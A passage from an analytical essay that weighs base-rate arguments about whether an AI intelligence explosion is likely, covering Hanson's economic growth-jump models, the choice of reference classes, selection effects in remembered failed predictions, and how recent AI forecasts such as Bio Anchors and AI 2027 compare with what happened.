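When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When a is large, the total is close to whichever of x and y is larger, so growth switches quickly to the new rate. When a is close to 0, the change is very gradual. The best-fitting value of a is 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming and helped it. In this model, the industrial economy on its own would double every 6.3 years. The observed doubling time is nearer 15 years because the transition is still under way.

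Hanson assumed that the next jump would raise the growth rate by the same factor as one of the earlier jumps. In the preferred model, those jumps shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240, and dividing 6.3 years by such factors gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives a range from under three weeks to four years. The two models fit history almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of up to 160. So people who agree on the reference class can still disagree widely about what to expect from it.

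The dates are even less reliable than the growth rates, as Hanson concluded. He assumed that the economy grows by a similar amount between jumps, and obtained several possible dates for the next one. Three of them, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when the paper appeared, and the rest run from 2032 to 2162. A forecaster who had trusted the earliest dates would have raised a false alarm. Hanson also tested the models using only data up to 1900. The simple sum implied that the economy would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model implied only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition about 40 years too late.

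The early data are also very sparse. Hanson's figures for the hunting era rest on two population estimates, for about two million BC and 750,000 BC. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built his own growth model wrote that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics may be no more enlightening than a verbal debate. In another version of his abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and much faster mode within a century.

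Some economists see continuous acceleration in the same history, where Hanson sees a few separate jumps. Recent decades suit Hanson's reading better, because growth has been steady since 1950, as one would expect between jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run accelerating trend. Hanson fitted world product with a hyperbola, the type of curve von Foerster used for population. The curve had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

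### A sceptic who expects a jump

Hanson cites the false alarms about automation and also expects the economy to accelerate enormously. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson (2008) wrote that another jump like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, so that the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. One way of counting put the jump at around 2075. (The range fits the preferred model's 6.3-year doubling time. Starting from the 15 years that the article mentions, the same factors give three weeks to three months.)

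Both views appear in Hanson's *AI Risk Again* (2023), and they are compatible because past false alarms are evidence against an early jump but not against an eventual one. The growth record also supports Hanson's doubt that one small project could outgrow everyone else, because large parts of the world sped up together in the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson expects the next transition to take about a decade.

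Hanson's jump is also a different event from the one Good described. In the 2008 article, growth takes off because machines can do most of the mental work that people do, and manufacturers can build them much faster than people can raise and educate children. Hanson says this does not depend on how fast machine intelligence improves. The economy could therefore jump without an intelligence explosion, so the growth record supports Good's argument only indirectly.

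### Inventions and species

Freitas-Groff's reference classes mostly concern whether superhuman AI would wipe out humanity or take control of its resources. Only the class of major inventions concerns transformation, which Freitas-Groff defines as change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or the invention of writing. Transformation doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since an invention can change the world without speeding up its own improvement.

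For this class, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of transformation as

(number of transformations + ½) ÷ (number of inventions + 1)

The added half keeps the estimate above zero even when no past invention succeeded. Over 50 years, the formula gives 17.8 per cent if the class contains only inventions that might have looked transformative in advance, and 1.3 per cent if it contains historic inventions in general. A weighted average of the estimates is about 9 or 14 per cent, depending on the type of average. The narrower class seems fairer to AI, which plainly looks transformative in advance. However, Freitas-Groff chose the inventions in it by asking which could have supported a story about changing the world, and such stories are easier to tell in hindsight about the inventions that succeeded.

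The same formula gives 5 per cent after no successes in 9 cases and half a per cent after none in 99, so taw's 0 per cent is too low even on taw's own terms.

For the species class, the estimate depends heavily on which species are included. About half of all large animal species died out in the period after humans spread across the world. If the class contains only humans, the share of such species that a newly intelligent species destroys is therefore 50 per cent. Freitas-Groff knew of no other great ape that had caused extinctions, so averaging over all eight great ape species gives 6.25 per cent. Averaging over some 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent.

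Freitas-Groff still considers the exercise useful because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results is informative, and readers can see which class someone must rely on to reach an extreme conclusion. Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the high figures depend heavily on what humans did to other animals. This is a good answer to the tennis objection if people treat the classes as a start to the argument. Combining the classes into a single number requires weights, which Freitas-Groff chose partly by intuition.

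### How special is one lifetime?

A sceptic can also compare the present with other periods of human history, rather than comparing AI with past forecasts or inventions. DeBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), argues that people should be as slow to believe they live at a special time as astronomers are to believe they live in a special place. If humanity lasts 300,000 years in all, which deBoer considers a cautious figure, a long life of 100 years covers, by deBoer's calculation, ".33%" of human history. Why should the most important period fall within that lifetime, especially when people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own age?

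Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, corrects the figure to 0.033 per cent. The error made deBoer's argument look ten times weaker than it was. Alexander's main objection, though, is that not all important events are spread evenly over time. Asteroid strikes are, so the chance that the largest asteroid of human history arrives in a given lifetime is indeed 0.03 per cent. Great playwrights are spread evenly across people, and about 7 per cent of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Great inventions come with technical and economic progress, much of which is recent.

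Alexander notes that the world economy has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life, so two-thirds of its present size is new. Alexander prefers to count in logarithms, so that each doubling counts equally, and this lowers the share to about 20 per cent. Productivity figures give 15 per cent, which Alexander adopts as the chance that the greatest advance in history so far falls in a lifetime like deBoer's. Farming and industry are two past changes large enough for Hanson to call singularities, so Alexander doubles the figure to about 30 per cent for a change of that size in our lifetime.

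The result depends on where the count of doublings begins. By Hanson's 2008 figures, the human economy has doubled about 26 times since the start of the hunting era. A tripling is about 1.6 doublings, or 6 per cent of those 26. If we replace Alexander's 15 per cent with 6, the final estimate drops from about 30 per cent to about 12.

DeBoer had anticipated part of this reply, pointing out that growth slowed about 50 years ago and that electricity, sanitation and modern medicines changed life more than the iPhone has. That is a fair reason to prefer a number below Alexander's, but it doesn't justify one as low as 0.03 per cent. Somebody born in England in 1760 could have used deBoer's calculation to rule out the Industrial Revolution. Alexander also warns against holding on to any such starting figure despite strong evidence. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 per cent,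 but someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should discard that number at once.

### Rules for choosing a class

One natural rule is to choose cases with similar causes. By that rule, the growth jumps and the population equation are better comparisons than prophecies, because a larger economy or population helped to produce the inventions that enlarged it further. But applying the rule requires knowing what would drive an intelligence explosion, which is what people disagree about. People who expect AI to improve itself will look for past feedback loops, while those who think the forecast comes from an old human appetite for dramatic futures will look for past prophecies.

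Different kinds of past cases may help answer different questions. Past prophecies are evidence about how far to trust the forecasters, while past growth jumps and inventions are evidence about how often such changes happen, whether or not anyone predicts them.

Another rule is to prefer the reference class with the most cases, which favours prophecies and inventions. Hanson has only two or three growth jumps, and an average of so few can easily mislead. But adding cases helps only if they are independent of each other and resemble the new one. A thousand failed predictions of the Second Coming would give a very precise base rate for religious prophecy, but they would not be evidence about software.

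The most useful rule may be to choose the class of past cases before knowing how they turned out. Someone who already knows the results can choose a class that supports almost any conclusion, as Yudkowsky complained. None of these classes fully follows the rule. When taw chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", everyone knew that the famous ones had failed, and Yudkowsky's pair of great transitions consists entirely of successes. Hanson's growth series comes somewhat closer, because he published it long before today's AI systems existed and tested it on data that stopped in 1900, but he still chose the form of the model knowing that farming and industry had happened.

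Since the rules disagree, it makes sense to use several classes and see how much the answer depends on their weights. Suppose a list of 99 failed prophecies suggests a chance of 0.5 per cent, major inventions 9 per cent and the growth jumps 12 per cent. Equal weights give about 7 per cent. Putting three-quarters of the weight on the prophecies and splitting the rest equally gives 3 per cent, and leaving the prophecies out gives between 10 and 11. These are rough chances of a transformation within 50 years or a lifetime, and an intelligence explosion is a narrower event. Still, a sceptic who wants a figure close to zero has to give the prophecies nearly all the weight, and the number of failures on the list does not justify that.

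## Are the failures people remember a fair sample?

Even a well-chosen reference class gives the wrong base rate if some of its cases are missing. Most people know past forecasts through quotations, anecdotes and lists, and a forecast's chance of appearing in one depends on how bold it was and what happened afterwards. A selection effect is the distortion that results when cases with one outcome are more likely to reach us. Several selection effects make past forecasts of runaway progress look worse than they were, but at least one makes them look better.

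### Cautious forecasters go unquoted

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did not expect attempts to imitate the brain's nerve cells on a computer to produce much "in the way of spectacular results within the next decade or two", barring a breakthrough in brain science. He was right, but hardly anyone quotes him, while Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years is among the most quoted in the field.

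Muehlhauser, who tracked down Shannon's remark, found that the vast majority of early publications on AI contain nothing about when human-level machines might arrive. He suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported fits this. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, none of them expected adult human-level AI within five years and only one within ten.

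AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives some reasons why predictions of early dates reach the public more often. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, and "AI is a long way off" is seldom news. Some late predictions also go unrecorded, as in AI Impacts' (2015) example of people who expect human-level AI after 2050 but don't mention it. Surveys mostly avoid this problem because every respondent gets the same question. They are still subject to the bias described in AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, because people who expect quick success are more likely to join the field and become its experts.

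These effects seem modest. AI Impacts puts the difference between the median forecasts in public statements and in surveys at less than a decade.

If bold forecasts got more attention in the 1960s, they probably get more attention now too, and the best-known predicted dates for an intelligence explosion are earlier than the ones most researchers would give. A proponent who uses publication bias to excuse the old failures should therefore discount today's headlines for the same reason.

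Michie's survey also shows how well a less selected group predicted. Of the 63 experts who answered, 37 (59 per cent) expected such a machine within 50 years. None had been built by 2023, so those 37 predictions were too early. The group's record is poor, though better than the famous quotations suggest.

### Successes become history

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within about a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one atom set off reactions in others, which release more particles. Physicists ran the first one in 1942. Szilard had foreseen a runaway process that a leading expert thought absurd, but people now tell the story as part of the history of physics and seldom include it when they list predictions of runaway progress.

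When an example of experts being too dismissive does come up, it is usually because someone went looking for it. The same is true of a popular example on the other side, that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. That fear was partly right, since rulers worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Everyone already knew that some past fears were mistaken and that some experts had been too dismissive, so one example of either should hardly change anyone's mind.

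How someone found an example matters as much as the example itself. Suppose Ann thinks 90 per cent of past alarms were false, and Ben thinks 50 per cent were. Both expect a determined searcher to find a false alarm, so neither learns anything when the searcher finds one. An alarm drawn at random from a complete list is more likely to be false if Ann is right than if Ben is, so a false alarm found that way would be some evidence for Ann's view. However, nobody has a complete list.

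Forgetting successes can change a base rate considerably. Suppose people make 20 forecasts, 4 come true and 16 fail, and people later remember 90 per cent of the failures but only 25 per cent of the successes. On average they will remember 14.4 failures and 1 success, so about one forecast in fifteen will seem to have come true, when it was really one in five.

People's tendency to remember failed forecasts better than successful ones helps a proponent only if some forecasts succeeded. Many forecasts of major technological change have, but we know that no forecast of an intelligence explosion has, because nobody could have missed one. If all 20 forecasts fail, the remembered failure rate and the true rate are both 100 per cent.

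### A list with no place for successes

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, which The Living Library credits to Patrick Grady, holds 37 records of predictions made between 1958 and 2026. According to its preface, it is meant neither to ridicule nor to vindicate. Its *Methodology & scope* rules require that the forecaster had an identifiable role in AI, named a specific year or short window, and left a traceable quotation. The forecast must also be closed (falsified by events or retracted by the forecaster) or prominent enough to log while still open.

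The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has no category for forecasts that came true, so every closed record is a failure and the archive can't provide a failure rate. It is still useful as a catalogue of dated misses, but few of them concern runaway progress. Of the 17 forecasts from before 2018 that it marks as falsified, only five are filed under "superintelligence" or "singularity". The rest include predictions about chess, radiologists, and whether an engineer's son would need a driving licence.

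Some of the closed records are also debatable. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' entry *Vernor Vinge* counts Vinge's forecast as falsified in 2023, because he wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". To avoid ambiguity, he added in the same essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year claim did miss, but his more careful window has four years left, so the forecast as a whole is still open.

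In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. He also made a forecast for 2038, which is still open. The archive lists only the 2010 prediction. That prediction failed and belongs in the archive, but listing it alone gives readers a worse impression of Moravec than listing both would. The archive also counts the 1970 quotation in *Life* that Marvin Minsky denied.

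Someone could compile an equally embarrassing list of sceptics who were wrong. In 1961, for example, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate between languages because translation needs intuition, which computers lack. A reader who saw only that list would conclude that sceptics are always wrong.

Compiling a fair list means recording forecasts before anyone knows how they will turn out, and then keeping all of them. The State of AI Report, an annual review from an investment firm, does this with its own predictions. Since 2018 it has graded 59 and counted 53 per cent as hits. The firm does the grading itself, and most of the predictions are about the near future, such as whether the chipmaker Nvidia would complete its purchase of Arm. The hit rate is no guide to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but it does show how different a record looks when successes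 are included.

### What the larger collections contain

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to use data in place of the famous anecdotes. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median of a group. When a forecaster gave a date only for AI slightly below or above human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

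The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) put it between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39 per cent). Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save themselves from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

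By 2012, 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed. The failed forecasts gave dates about as far ahead as the rest did, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that newer forecasts contained the same errors. This is weak evidence, because 15 cases are too few to compare patterns closely. The midpoint rule can also count a forecast as failed too early. It would reduce Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 to the single year 2017, which has passed, although the range has not ended.

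The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence. If their dates differ by fifty years, most of them must be badly wrong, whenever AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect this, because research on expertise finds that experts judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain about any date for AI. A wider range of dates includes earlier ones too, so this conclusion doesn't imply that AI is far away.

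The collection was less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts from a collection with the same origin and found that 46 came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site created by the institute whose contractors had collected the forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks that people with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set. Only five of the forecasts date from before 1971, so the data cover very little of the long history that people often draw from them.

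Muehlhauser also read several histories of AI and dates the peak of optimism to between 1956 and 1973. Some early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought, and some expected to find out how the mind works within a few years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades, partly because the earlier failures had embarrassed them. This is his impression from reading, not a count, but he found that the histories broadly agreed that the mood had changed by the mid-1970s.

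If he is right, most of the field's false alarms about human-level AI came from one period and a small group of people who shared a few mistaken assumptions, so they are not dozens of independent failures spread over seventy years. A sceptic can answer that a shared assumption misled nearly all the field's most prominent optimists for well over a decade, and that today's optimists talk to one another at least as much.

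### Did AI safety advocates cry wolf?

Critics also often say that people who warn about the dangers of AI have predicted disaster with each new system and been wrong every time, but they seldom quote a prediction whose date has passed. The best-known warnings of 2023 contain no such prediction. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest systems gave no date for a catastrophe. Neither did the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many AI researchers signed, nor Yudkowsky's article in *Time* arguing for a shutdown. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved wrong before 2043. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, its stated worry was misuse, such as disinformation, not a takeover.

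Some campaigners asked governments to restrict models of a size that companies soon released without any catastrophe. Those proposals look too strict in hindsight, but asking for a safeguard is different from predicting that disaster will follow without it.

The charge has some basis, though. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions includes two early forecasts by Yudkowsky. It lists the first, made in 1996, as a prediction for 2021, though the passage it quotes contains no year. In the second, from 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that a self-improving "seed AI" would go critical between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". That was a forecast of an intelligence explosion, and the whole period passed without one. It is a clearer false alarm than most of the famous quotations from the 1960s, and Yudkowsky later became one of the most prominent voices on AI risk.

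Yudkowsky has since generally declined to give dates. This protects a forecaster from being wrong, and sceptics are entitled to find it convenient.

### The record before a first time

Even a carefully compiled list of forecasts of an intelligence explosion cannot contain a success today, because no explosion has happened. The same was true of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts of human-level AI. In 2012 there was no human-level AI, so each forecast had either failed or was still open. The failure rate among the settled forecasts was therefore bound to be 100 per cent, whether human-level AI was going to arrive in 2030 or never.

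Listing the people who predicted too early a date adds nothing about their success rate. It does show how many of them there were, how early they began and what they expected. A long wait can still count against an event being close, and how much it counts can be calculated.

It also depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish steady effort, whose results people predict fairly well, from new insights, whose timing is very hard to predict. Even video games, which take a lot of creative design, seldom come out absurdly later than announced. Each year of waiting brings human-level AI closer if it needs only more of the same effort, but if it needs a new idea, the wait so far is a poor guide to how much longer it will take.

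### Alarms that nobody would survive

A stronger claim is that some true alarms go unrecorded because nobody survives them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calculates how much this could distort estimates of the risk of natural disasters. If half of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer a catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, and intelligent life survives it on only one in ten of those, there will be 550 surviving populations. Only 50 of them, or 9 per cent, will find a catastrophe in their history, although the true chance was 50 per cent. Survivors who relied on their own history would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

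In general, if a catastrophe has probability P and people survive it with probability Q, the share of survivors who find one in their past is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

As Q approaches zero, so does the whole expression. If a catastrophe kills everyone, no survivor ever finds one, however common such catastrophes are.

The Cold Button Issues blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this to failed prophecies. People can notice that a doomsday preacher was wrong only if the world survives, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

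One reader of the post objected that survival is itself evidence. Suppose there are 100 safe worlds, where no disaster ever comes, and 100 dangerous ones, where disaster kills everyone half the time. Afterwards, 100 safe worlds and 50 dangerous ones still have people in them, none of whom remembers a disaster. Two-thirds of the inhabited worlds are safe, so someone who finds herself alive has reason to think her world is safe. On this view, the evidence from survival cancels out the bias in the survivors' clean history, and they can take the record at face value. The blogger replied that survival differs from ordinary evidence because nobody could have observed the alternative. They did not resolve the disagreement, which depends on whether a person may treat her own existence as something that might not have happened.

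Dynomight (2024) argues in *Datasets that change the odds you exist* that how much a run of years without disaster should lower a risk estimate depends on how sure someone was of the estimate beforehand, and that the possibility of not existing is a distraction. Dynomight imagines a person in 1962 who puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1 per cent, after which 62 years pass without one. Her estimate should fall to about 0.64 per cent if it was a rough guess, but only to 0.99 per cent if she was nearly certain of it. The calculation would be the same if a war would only have sent her home from a game instead of killing her.

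Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated how large this distortion could be in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They argue from our species' 200,000 years of survival that its yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. They then checked whether luck could explain that survival. Suppose species typically went extinct after 1,000 years but needed a million years to become able to study their past. The few that developed this ability would have done so unusually fast, in about 1,000 years, and would see only a short history. A long history is therefore evidence of safety even for lucky survivors. In the researchers' simplest model, allowing for luck less than doubled the upper limit. The distortion became severe only if the ability to study the past takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

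Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, agree that the Earth's survival alone can't show that such disasters are rare. They use the ages of planets instead, and find that external catastrophes capable of destroying the Earth happen at most about once in a billion years.

Neither limit covers AI, because our ancestors never faced it. But the anthropic shadow has little effect in this case anyway. Good's forecast failed because nobody built the machine, not because we were lucky. If the world had narrowly escaped several fatal intelligence explosions, there should also be some near misses, or explosions that didn't kill everyone, and there are none. The argument also applies only to alarms about extinction. Good expected the machines to take over the problems of science, and people would have survived to remember that.

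### Forgotten failures

Sceptics can reply that memory also favours successful predictions. Szilard is famous because he was right, and hardly anyone can name the people who made equally grand predictions in 1933 and were wrong. Most failed forecasts are dull, and most of the people who made them never became famous enough to quote.

If people instead remember only 10 per cent of the failures and half of the successes in the earlier example, they remember on average 1.6 of the 16 failures and 2 of the 4 successes. The failure rate then seems to be 44 per cent, when it was really 80. Whether memory makes forecasters look better or worse depends on which kind of forecast people forget faster, and that probably differs by subject.

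When someone checks a large batch of predictions, the results can be dismal. *futurist predictions* graded the forecasts of well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil, a prominent forecaster of the singularity, an accuracy of 7 per cent. Many of these forecasts are vague enough to argue over, so a more lenient grader would have found a higher figure, but leniency alone seems unlikely to make the record good.

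There must also be false alarms about an intelligence explosion in old magazines, mailing lists and conversations that nobody has collected, so the sceptic's true total is larger than the famous cases suggest. It is harder to tell how much larger, because many forgotten forecasters were probably repeating Good, Moravec or Kurzweil, and a repeated forecast fails for the same reason as the original. To strengthen their case, sceptics would need to find forecasters who reached their dates by different reasoning.

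## Which forecasters of AI progress have been right so far?

A list of false alarms includes forecasts of too much progress too soon but omits forecasts of too little. Anyone who trusts believers in an intelligence explosion less because of their misses should also trust doubters less because of theirs. Since about 2020, people have made enough numerical forecasts about AI to compare the two.

Most of these forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. An intelligence explosion also requires AI progress to accelerate, and someone might predict exam scores well and still be wrong about whether it will.

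### What superforecasters expected in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

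| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a fairer measure of the experts' lead than multiplying each group's probabilities across all four questions, which would make the full set of outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures. Multiplying assumes that the four results were independent, but the same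 improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one test than to four.

The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but in that field their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change.

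The tournament shows that a good general record did little to keep forecasters from underestimating AI. Superforecasters typically start from base rates, and the argument from false alarms is a case for doing the same, but on AI that habit made their forecasts less accurate. The tournament doesn't show that optimists about technology forecast better in general.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as biological anchors. Cotra used comparisons from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, and the resulting range of dates centred on the 2050s.

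In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander praises everything about Cotra's Bio Anchors model except the date. Cotra was right that larger models would drive progress, and foresaw the present boom. Where contemporaries challenged the model's assumptions, Cotra has mostly proved right. But Alexander no longer finds the 2050s plausible, because most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

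That verdict is premature in one respect. The 2050s have not arrived, so Alexander is comparing Cotra's forecast with newer opinions, not with an outcome. If it would be unfair to call Moravec wrong about 2038 already, it would also be unfair to call Cotra wrong now.

Enough time has passed to test Cotra's short-range forecasts. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a recent speed-up. A month later Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

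### Yudkowsky's mixed record

Yudkowsky erred in the other direction, at least when he was young. Ben Garfinkel collected his early predictions in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, to warn readers against deferring too much to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, by 2010, and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. Two years later he predicted that a self-improving AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020, and thought his own small team could build it.

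Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first of these forecasts, and he later abandoned much of the thinking behind them. That is a reason to give them less weight, but they are still relevant because his case for a sudden intelligence explosion dates from the same years.

Yudkowsky did better on the Olympiad. In a debate that began in late 2021, Paul Christiano put 8 per cent on an AI winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky put at least 16 per cent on it, about seven times the superforecasters' probability. Both men thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky was closer. One better forecast doesn't make up for his early misses, though it does count against treating them as proof that he always expects too much.

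### A scenario for 2026

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of AI progress up to 2026. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that language models at the time could not keep up a conversation and needed coaxing to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. Alexander thought that by 2025 the scenario read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

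Alexander is a friendly judge, having worked with Kokotajlo on the next scenario, and his verdict is an impression rather than a score. Kokotajlo was clearly weaker on propaganda, which he expected AI to make far more powerful. One of his later co-authors, quoted in the AI blog Second Thoughts, conceded that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". There is also a selection effect, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and Kokotajlo's scenario is famous partly because its predictions held up well.

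Even so, Kokotajlo published a forecast in 2021 of something like the AI of 2025, which few people expected at the time. But the scenario says little about runaway progress because it stops in 2026. Kokotajlo promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but joined OpenAI a year later and never published it.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). This month-by-month scenario describes an intelligence explosion in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027.

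AI 2027 treated 2027 as the modal year, meaning the single most likely one, but newspapers often reported it as a confident prediction. The median, the date by which a forecaster gives even odds, comes later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that detail makes any story less likely to come true.

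The scenario's specific numbers make it easier to grade than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this themselves.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

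The best SWE-bench score had started at 72 per cent, so AI systems made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the increase may come from leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. The update also notes some misses in the scenario's story. As far as the team could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The team also thought Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of the scenario's security level, because they were not yet secure against current AI agents.

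A sceptic will care most about research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, because an intelligence explosion depends on it. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift had reached only 17 per cent of what they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. The forecasters had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, so their figure for the end of 2025 was only about as high as their original figure for the start. One reply to Second Thoughts stressed that AI companies' revenue had exceeded the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but they can pay a great deal for a product that does little for research.

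### A curve that reaches infinity

Critics also attacked the calculations behind the scenario. The best-known critic, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. One of the models extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. The authors gave about 40 per cent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the total time for all of them is

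4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, so the curve has a finite-time singularity, like the one in von Foerster's population formula. Titotal noted that the curve would put superhuman coders before the end of 2029 even if the horizon began at a nanosecond and the target were a trillion years. Titotal accepts that such a curve might work as an approximation for a short period, but finds no good evidence for choosing it, or for choosing 10 per cent.

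*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025, reports the effect of fixing every problem that titotal and another critic had raised, along with a few the AI 2027 team found itself. With Lifland's settings, the model's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. It also admitted that its thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped and that it had not checked before publication how well the model fitted past data.

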